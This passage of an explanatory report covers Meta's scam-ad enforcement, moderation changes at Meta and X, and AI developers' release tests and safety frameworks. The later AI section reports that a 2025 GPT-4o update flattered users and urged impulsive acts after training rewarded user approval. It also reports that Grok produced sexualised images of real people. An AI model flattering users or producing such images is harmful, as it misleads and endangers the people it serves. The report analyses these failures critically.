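Verification alone is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 90%. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If two-thirds of the bad ads came from unverified advertisers, blocking all of those advertisers would still leave a third of the bad ads. Verification makes it harder for a banned fraudster to return, but verified advertisers can still run fraudulent ads.

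Neither set of figures covers the effects in other countries. Advertisers on Meta can choose several countries at once, and when Taiwan's rule blocked an ad, the software showed it more often in the remaining countries. Staff wrote in March 2025 that revenue had moved this way and that the harm would move too. The rerouting kept Meta's losses small, but it also meant that part of the harm avoided in Taiwan fell on users elsewhere. Staff concluded that verification would move scams to other countries unless Meta enforced it worldwide.

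### Verifying every advertiser

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had reached more than 90%. A very large advertising business can therefore do this, although it took Google years. In April 2025 Meta staff reviewed online forums where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that "it is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google". They did not say why, so the finding does not establish that verification was the reason. Consultants whom Meta hired to study the Chinese market found that advertisers were using AI to forge identity documents.

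Meta estimated that it could verify advertisers in any country in less than six weeks. Doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion and could eventually reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion a year at the 2024 level. It would also threaten sales of a verification badge that costs businesses up to $349.99 a month. Policy staff planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, but leaders postponed and then cancelled the plan. Reuters found no record of the reason.

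Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside more effective tools. The 29% figure partly supports this. He also said that 70% of Meta's revenue came from verified advertisers by the end of 2025, up from the 55% staff recorded for 2024.

While Meta held off, it tried to persuade governments not to require verification. Japanese officials judged its progress against scam ads by searching the Ad Library, a public database of ads on its platforms. In 2024, Meta staff worked out which words and celebrity names people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. They wanted such ads to be "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Japan did not require verification, and Meta added the method to a "playbook" for other countries.

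Stone replied that deleting an ad from the library also removes it from Facebook and Instagram, so fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platforms. The deletions protected some users, but they also made the searches a poor measure of the ads that remained, because Meta had removed scams specifically from the ads that officials inspected. JPMorgan's new risk model similarly made its regulator's information less reliable.

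### Whether scam ads have declined

Meta's main evidence of progress is that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% in the 18 months to November 2025. It had also removed more than 134 million scam ads that year. Penalty bids and wider verification may well have contributed to the fall in reports.

A fall in reports can also mean that users have given up reporting. In 2023 safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid reports a week. Those reports concerned fraudulent messages, not ads, but users whose reports were ignored or rejected could have concluded that reporting was pointless. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* raised a similar doubt about relying on the decline in reports.

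Platformer also noted that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, and took this as a sign that Meta was doing worse. Removal counts are ambiguous, since a company can remove more ads because it looks harder or because it attracts more scams. A fair comparison would need the fraudulent share of all ads shown to users, which no platform publishes.

### Lawsuits and inquiries up to December 2026

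The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, accusing it of knowingly exposing users to fraud. Santa Clara County in California sued Meta on 11 May 2026. BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), a statement from a law firm representing the county, accuses Meta of charging scammers a premium, limiting enforcement with revenue guardrails and helping to create scam ads with AI. The county wants a court order, civil penalties and money for victims. It also alleges that Meta's promises about fighting scams were part of the deception, according to The Star's *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026).

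BLB&G's case page, *People of the State of California v. Meta*, describes the $7 billion as more than 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue. The $7 billion is about 4% of that revenue, and the 10% figure is for the broader $16 billion estimate, which Meta disputes.

Rhode Island became the first state to bring such a case on 22 October 2026, under its law against deceptive trade practices (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). Meta called the suit "unfounded". Stone said that the attorney general had refused to discuss the company's protections and ignored the full range of its work (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). The complaint relies partly on Reuters' reporting, so it does not independently confirm the internal figures.

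Private plaintiffs have had difficulty suing Meta over scam ads. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action by investors because federal securities law barred their state-law claims (Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). In August 2026 Meta sought to dismiss another case, over fake investment ads that used real advisers' faces, under Section 230, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post (Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). A judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" in a suit by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated (Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*). Three users who said they had lost money to cryptocurrency scams also sued Meta in September (MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*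 (2026)).

The claim that Meta's AI helps write the ads matters because Section 230 covers material that others provide. During Horwitz's test, Meta's software suggested ten versions of his ad, one of which promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". He declined to use them.

European regulators have gone further than American ones. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor taken effective measures against them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It found that millions of such ads had appeared billions of times in the EU. The Commission suggested advertiser verification, easier reporting and better training for reviewers, among other changes. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million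 accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

Meta can still contest the decision. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue of nearly $201 billion. That maximum is well above both the $1 billion in fines Meta had expected and a year's revenue from its riskiest ads.

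Two weeks before the EU's announcement, Sezen Yeşil, Meta's public policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan, said that the company had verified 50% of its advertisers. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) gave Meta's target as 90%, a level Google had already passed in 2025. The 50% may refer only to Turkey, and it measures the share of advertisers rather than revenue, so it does not contradict Stone's earlier statement that verified advertisers supplied 70% of revenue.

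## Content moderation at Meta and X, 2022 to 2026: loosened rules and disputed motives

Meta also uses software to decide which user posts stay up. In January 2025 it announced it would remove fewer, accepting more harmful content in return for fewer mistaken removals. Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and later renamed X, had already loosened its moderation by dismissing staff and readmitting banned users. The case for loosening is stronger for posts than for scam ads, because removing a lawful post silences someone. The motives are harder to establish, because far fewer internal documents are public.

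### How software removes a post

A classifier, a program trained on posts that people have labelled, estimates the probability that a new post breaks a rule. If the probability passes the platform's threshold for removal, the software removes the post. If it is lower, the software may demote the post (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. Authors can appeal to correct wrongful removals (false positives), and users can report violations that the software missed (false negatives).

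Suppose a classifier scores 100,000 posts, of which 3,000 break the rules. The numbers are invented.

| Threshold for removal | Posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Rule-breaking posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3,000 | 450 | 450 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 150 | 1,150 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 30 | 2,030 |

Raising the threshold from 60% to 80% spares 300 harmless posts and leaves up another 700 that break the rules. The change is worthwhile if removing a harmless post is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as leaving up one that breaks the rules. That is plausible when the rule bans mild insults but not when it bans calls to violence, so a platform has good reason to set different thresholds for different rules.

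Mistakes also fall from 15% to 7.5% of removals. A company that published only this figure would appear to improve each time it raised the threshold, no matter how much harmful content it let through.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced the changes on 7 January 2025 in a blog post called "More speech, fewer mistakes":

- Automated systems would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For lesser violations, Meta would generally wait for a user's report.
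- The systems would need much more confidence before removing a post.
- Meta would end most demotions of posts that its software merely suspected of breaking the rules, and require more confidence for the rest.
- In the United States, Community Notes would replace independent fact-checkers. Users write these notes to add context to a post, and other users rate them.
- Meta would drop some of its restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. The new rules on hateful conduct let users call gay and transgender people mentally ill.

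The first three of these changes affected how hard Meta looked for violations and how sure it had to be before acting, and only the last changed what users were allowed to say about other people.

Meta had reason to think it was removing too much. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, excluding its action against large-scale spam. It was removing millions of posts a day, so hundreds of thousands of those may have been harmless. In the video *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Mark Zuckerberg (2025) described the change as a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent people's posts.

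Waiting for reports works only if someone who sees a bad post objects to it and the company responds. Members of a hostile group are unlikely to report one another. Meta also had a poor record of responding to reports, at least for those about fraudulent messages.

Meta had begun to weaken its limits on misinformation before 2025. It used to reduce the reach of posts awaiting a fact-checker's verdict, but Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that Zuckerberg had already ended that practice. False stories could then spread freely during the wait, which may be when most people see them.

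### Fewer mistakes, or fewer removals

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the number of mistaken removals in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. The company had switched off some inaccurate systems, added signals to improve others, raised thresholds and sometimes required several layers of review. By the summer, Meta said the fall had exceeded 75%.

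These figures count mistakes, so they would fall if Meta removed less content, even if its accuracy stayed the same. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, argued that the improvement came partly from looking for fewer violations. Meta did remove less in many policy areas. It also reported fewer appeals and fewer restored posts, but either better accuracy or fewer removals could explain those declines.

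Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure of accuracy. Meta first reported it in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so precision may have improved a lot or hardly at all. By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which suggests that it did improve on Instagram.

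Precision covers only posts that Meta acted on, so it does not measure how many violations the company missed. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company estimates it by relabelling a sample of those posts, and a third person settles disagreements when two reviewers check the same post. The method is reasonable, but Meta is evaluating its own decisions.

### Meta's figures on harmful content

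Meta tracks the violations it misses by estimating prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. It has repeatedly said that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation after January 2025. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose much more.

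| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Rose again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
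| Last quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The latest prevalence figure, roughly one view in 500, is about three times the figure from before the changes. Some of the rise comes from a change in measurement, and Meta also said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help estimate prevalence. But Meta blamed the loosening for part of the increase. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) said that the company's effort to reduce mistakes had raised the prevalence of violent content and that it had since taken steps to limit the effect. Prevalence fell at the end of 2025 after Meta adjusted its detection, which also suggests that the detection settings affect it.

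Prevalence has another weakness as a measure of harm, because Meta counts only what its current rules forbid. When it relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, it stopped counting posts that the new rules allowed. Prevalence could therefore stay level while users saw more of the material that the old rules banned, much as JPMorgan's measured risk fell when it changed its model. The bullying figure is narrower still, because it includes only cases that a reviewer can recognise without knowing the context, according to the bullying section of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. It therefore omits a private joke that only its target would recognise as cruel.

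Meta also credited large language models with helping to reduce nudity and sexual content on Facebook by closing gaps in enforcement. The prevalence of this content fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. Precision did not fall over the same period.

### What outsiders found on Facebook

The largest outside comparison comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that has long criticised social media companies. It examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta's changes. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported that violent threats quadrupled. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

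The comparison's main weakness is that the second period began as Donald Trump returned to the White House. Anger at politicians may have grown for reasons unrelated to moderation, and the study had no comparison group that experienced the same politics under the old rules. The Anti-Defamation League's count of antisemitic comments on the pages of Jewish members of Congress has the same limitation. It rose from 6.5 to 29.9 a day, according to the JNS opinion article *The data makes it undeniable*.

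Meta replied to CCDH that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". Meta's statement and CCDH's findings could both be right, because users post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. An extra 23,000 hateful comments would not visibly change a global average, though they could change daily life for the 100 people who received them. Meta also allows harsher criticism of public figures than of private individuals, so it may have judged some of the comments acceptable.

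In June 2025 three advocacy organizations, UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out, published a survey of about 7,000 users from groups they considered most at risk, such as women and LGBTQ people. Most said that harmful content had increased. The survey can show that many of these users felt less safe, but the organizations had no matching survey from before the rules changed, and people worried about the new rules may have been more willing to answer.

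Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, had said in April 2025 that Meta announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not published any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. The board asked Meta to assess that effect. Meta created and funded the board through a trust, but the board's members do not report to the company's managers. Meta had to follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

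### Twitter after October 2022

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 and dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees a week later. X later told Australia's online safety regulator that by May 2023 it had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% worldwide and its trust and safety engineers by 80%. In November 2022, after polling users on each decision, Musk restored Trump's account and promised an amnesty for most other suspended users. The next month Twitter dissolved its council of outside safety advisers.

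*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) followed users who posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022, and found that the hateful share of their tweets quadrupled immediately after Musk bought Twitter. The share then fell, but tended to stay above the highest levels of the previous month. The total number of hateful tweets also increased sharply, while a sample of ordinary tweets stayed stable, so a general rise in activity does not explain the increase.

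The first jump in hate speech came days before the layoffs and the amnesty, so neither could have caused it. Twitter's head of safety said at the time that about 300 accounts had sent more than 50,000 tweets containing the same slur, apparently to suggest that the rules had changed. A belief that nobody would enforce the rules may have been enough to cause the jump. Staff cuts and restored accounts are more plausible causes of the hate speech that lasted. A follow-up by some of the same researchers in the journal *PLOS ONE* found that the weekly rate remained about 50% higher until at least May 2023, but the study could not separate the effects of particular decisions.

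Musk said in November 2022 that views of hate speech had fallen by a third. The researchers counted posts rather than views, so his claim does not contradict their findings. A platform that demotes hateful posts can reduce their views while users write more of them. Counts of slurs are also crude, because some people quote a slur to condemn it and many hateful posts contain none. *X-posing Free Speech* (2024), which tracked 32 ethnic slurs for a month before the takeover and a month after, criticised earlier work for measuring mostly volume. It also collected data on how users interacted with hateful posts.

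These studies relied on data that Twitter had given academics free of charge, and the company ended that access in 2023. Whatever its reason, the decision removed the best test of Musk's claim about views and much of outsiders' ability to check the platform.

### Advertisers as a check

Advertising had supplied about 90% of Twitter's revenue, and large brands do not want their names beside racist posts. Many paused their advertising within weeks of Musk's takeover. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Apple, Disney and IBM were among the companies that stopped advertising that November, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and after Media Matters, a campaign group, reported that ads had appeared next to pro-Nazi content.

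In this case, commercial pressure favoured the safeguard. In the model from the opening section, when an advertiser leaves, the platform bears a larger share of the harm from a bad post, so the best threshold for removing the post is lower. X responded partly by giving advertisers tools to keep their ads away from chosen words and accounts, which protected brands but not the people whom the posts attacked.

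Pressure from advertisers also depended on an owner who cared about the money. In November 2023 Musk told departing advertisers to "go fuck yourself", and he was wealthy enough to absorb the losses. In August 2024 X sued an advertisers' association and several companies, accusing them of an illegal boycott. Within days the association closed its brand safety programme, saying it lacked the money to continue. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission allowed two of the largest advertising agencies to merge on condition that they would not coordinate to steer clients away from publishers because of the publishers' politics. Companies can still leave a platform individually, but acting together has become riskier.

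Meta is harder to pressure through advertiser boycotts because millions of small businesses advertise with it. More than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech in July 2020, but its revenue still grew that quarter.

### Cost, engagement, politics and free expression

Zuckerberg's own explanation deserves weight because he had defended free expression in a speech at Georgetown University in 2019, long before Trump's second victory, and because some independent experts shared his concern about mistakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation made many errors, including against LGBTQ content, and said it supported freer expression whatever the political motive. The EFF also hoped Meta would apply the lighter rules evenly, not just to heated topics in American politics.

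A sincere belief doesn't explain the timing of Meta's changes. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that Zuckerberg named the "recent elections" as a catalyst. *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) described Meta's executives as moving quickly after the election to repair their relations with conservatives. When a reporter asked Trump whether the changes were a response to his past threats against Zuckerberg, he answered, "Probably." Trump had no inside knowledge, but his incoming government could influence antitrust cases and foreign regulation that mattered greatly to Meta. Political pressure of this kind is also commercial, since a hostile government can cost a company more than losing an advertiser would.

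The evidence that Meta acted to save money or increase engagement is weaker. Waiting for reports reduces the number of cases to review, and angry posts may attract more comments. But no public document shows that Meta's leaders weighed either effect when they made the decision, although its finance staff did weigh revenue from scam ads. In December 2025 Meta said that more advanced AI would need less human review in some areas, which would cut costs. It also reported that in one test the new models found celebrity impersonators better than its existing software and reviewers.

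At Twitter, cost clearly influenced the layoffs. Musk said the company was losing more than $4 million a day, and the purchase had left it with about $13 billion of debt. Cost does not explain the amnesty for suspended accounts, which drove away advertisers. Musk had campaigned against what he saw as political censorship before buying the company, and he kept the policy while it was losing him money. That is better evidence of conviction than a profitable decision would be, although owning an influential platform may have benefited him politically.

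### What the Digital Services Act kept in place

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users in the EU protections that American law does not. Platforms must offer an easy way to report illegal content and a way to challenge moderation decisions. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess their services' risks every year, take reasonable measures against them, submit to outside audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission enforces these duties and can impose large fines.

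The law leaves the definition of illegal speech to other EU and national laws, so it could not stop Meta from relaxing its own rules on lawful but hateful posts. It also does not require fact-checking, but Meta still paid for fact-checking in the EU in June 2026, according to The Star. The duty to assess and reduce risks may be one reason, since Meta would have had to justify ending the programme there.

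Reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram took 11 to 20 clicks, and users saw messages suggesting that they consult a lawyer first, which the Commission called "emotionally manipulative". On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding, as it announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. According to the Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will reach the form in two clicks, find some details already filled in and choose from common categories instead of writing a legal explanation. People who appeal against a removal will be able to explain why and attach up to three files.

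These improvements matter more now that Meta relies on user reports to find lesser violations. They have also been slow, as the Commission opened its case in April 2024 and Meta has until the end of March 2027 to comply. The Commission's separate preliminary finding on scam ads came three days after Meta's promises became binding.

X received the first fine under the DSA, €120 million, in December 2025. According to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), X was fined for the misleading design of its blue "verified" checkmark, a lack of transparency and its failure to give researchers public data. The fine did not concern X's decisions to leave particular posts up, but access to data would let outsiders test what X says about those decisions. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the problems within six months, subject to an independent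 audit. It did so even though its advisory board of national regulators had found the plan inadequate overall (MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026)).

X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support the company, accusing the Commission of overreach against American businesses (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*), so European regulators are under political pressure too. The Commission said it had plenty of evidence and would defend its decision.

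In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, to undress real people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

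Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X had added Grok without covering it in these reports, much as some brokers had added trading venues without controls. Vergnolle argues that the law required X to include Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December 2026.

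## AI developers' release tests and safety commitments, 2025 to 2026

The companies that build the most advanced AI models largely write their own rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. In 2025 and 2026, two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, changed their rules to take into account what competitors might do. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that some of its testers had doubts about. But in September 2026, it cancelled a more capable model shortly before the planned launch.

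Most of the evidence comes from the companies' published policies and announcements. Few internal messages are public, so the motives are harder to establish than at Boeing or Countrywide.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which tests and protections a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. Developers usually write these policies as conditional promises, such as that if a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, the developer will add strong protections against misuse and theft before continuing. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months.

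Before a release, developers test what a model can do and how it behaves. Automated tests give the model thousands of questions or tasks and score the results. In red teaming, people try to make the model misbehave. Developers also test alignment, which is how well the model does what people want.

A safety framework is more like a soft limit than a hard one, because no software stops a company from releasing a model that has crossed a threshold. The company's own managers also decide whether a model has crossed one.

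### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company withdrew the update within days and described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

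The problem arose during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's signals covered matters such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

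An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the candid answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings have a weight of *u* and the main signal has the rest, the scores are

candid: 8 − 3*u*; flattering: 6 + 3*u*.

The flattering answer scores higher once *u* exceeds one third. Adding another signal was enough to outweigh whatever discouraged flattery, so OpenAI would not have had to remove it.

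### Why the tests did not stop the launch

OpenAI ran several kinds of check on the update.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not block the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |
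| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in practice | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Test for flattery | None in the release process | |

The user trial was a poor check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings, then used ratings to help judge the result. If people rate flattery highly, both the training and the trial will favour it. Similarly, Countrywide's loan processors checked details they had entered themselves.

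The expert testers gave OpenAI some evidence that did not depend on ratings. The company considered whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". The testers who wanted caution had to outweigh favourable numbers with an impression, a burden of proof similar to the one NASA's engineers faced.

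The testers' warning was milder than NASA's. They had not explicitly named flattery as a problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had not added a test for it to the release process. This was closer to omitting a safeguard than to overruling a clear objection.

OpenAI was able to reverse the decision. It monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday the model's behavior was clearly a problem. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the flattering version for up to five days, and the company could not undo anything they had done on its advice.

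OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly and user trials looked good. It had previously used its deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. OpenAI also added tests for flattery and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

### Reporting and lawsuits about engagement

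OpenAI's account of the update does not mention revenue, a deadline or competitors. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the update had done well in its trial partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. They also reported that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff about severe competitive pressure and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

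The October goal came six months after the update, so it cannot explain the April decision. The finding about returning users is more relevant, because it means one result in the update's favour also measured commercial success. It does not show that anyone knowingly accepted harm to keep users coming back.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In an amended complaint, they alleged that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm to increase engagement, replacing an instruction to refuse with instructions to keep talking. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to sources of help. The change in instructions could have been meant to protect users, since a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave someone in distress alone. Internal records from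 the time would be better evidence of OpenAI's reasons than the wording of the rules.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with severe harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so flattery was outside its scope. OpenAI revised the framework in the same month as the GPT-4o update, and wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

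OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Announcing the change would make it harder to loosen a safeguard quietly, as JPMorgan did with its risk model. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the other conditions. The third condition also becomes easier to meet as competitors become less safe, because once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, a second one may add little to the total risk, even if it is just as dangerous.

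According to Fortune (2025), critics objected to several points, including the clause and OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation risk voluntary. The Decoder noted that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the revised framework was vague about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

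### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally went further, requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to early wording quoted by PC Gamer. In May 2025 the policy still contained a specific version of that promise. If a new model became as capable as one that needed stricter security, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented" that security (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025)).

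In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, separating its own plans from a more demanding list of measures that it thought the whole industry should take. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required protections are not ready | Use temporary measures that are equally protective, or withdraw the model; pause training of equally capable models until security is in place | Publish an assessment of the risks and explain why the benefits justify them |
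| Competitors have weaker protections | Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements | Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models only if it has a clear lead or if all its leading competitors have strong protections |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, plus the board and an outside trust if the argument relies heavily on competitors' risks |
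| Outside review | Yearly check on whether Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus expert review of reports on highly capable models if Anthropic redacts them significantly |

Neither of the two promises to delay would apply in the situation that seems most likely in a close race, in which several companies are about equally advanced and at least one has weak protections. Anthropic would then have no lead, and its competitors would not all be safe.

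Anthropic's 2026 revision made a general rule of an exception that was already in its 2025 policy. In a footnote to the 2025 version, the company said it might lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

The revision also strengthened some safeguards. Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, its existing set of measures for models that might help people make weapons. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic), but the clarification does not oblige it to pause. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, still had a separate appendix for the competitor commitments (Anthropic's *Responsible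 Scaling Policy* (2026)).

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

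Anthropic's second reason was that governments had moved slowly and were prioritising competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". The company said it could have defined its future standards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

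According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it published the new text and its reasons. But in 2025 it had also described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections, so readers had grounds to expect the commitment to last until such models arrived.

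The timing of Anthropic's change is less suspicious than that of JPMorgan's, though not irrelevant. JPMorgan changed its model during a breach, whereas Anthropic changed its policy before it had concluded that any model required protections it lacked. Two weeks earlier, however, Anthropic had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing that threshold would not by itself have forced a pause, because the old policy required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing the wrong goals.

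Anthropic made a smaller change, more like JPMorgan's, in May 2025. It narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the month it first applied ASL-3 protections. The standard had required protection against insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic called the revision minor. It made the standard easier to meet just as the company had to meet it, but no public document shows whether that was the reason for the change.

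That same month also provided the best evidence that Anthropic could keep to its policy, when it applied the ASL-3 protections although it was not certain that its model had crossed the threshold for them. To comply, it had developed better software for blocking dangerous requests. The company said the cost had been reasonable, which helps explain why it kept this commitment and gave up the more expensive ones.

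### Does holding back alone reduce risk?

Both companies argue that one developer's restraint may not make the world safer. Anthropic wrote that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful developers would also lose the ability to study the most advanced models and influence how others used them.

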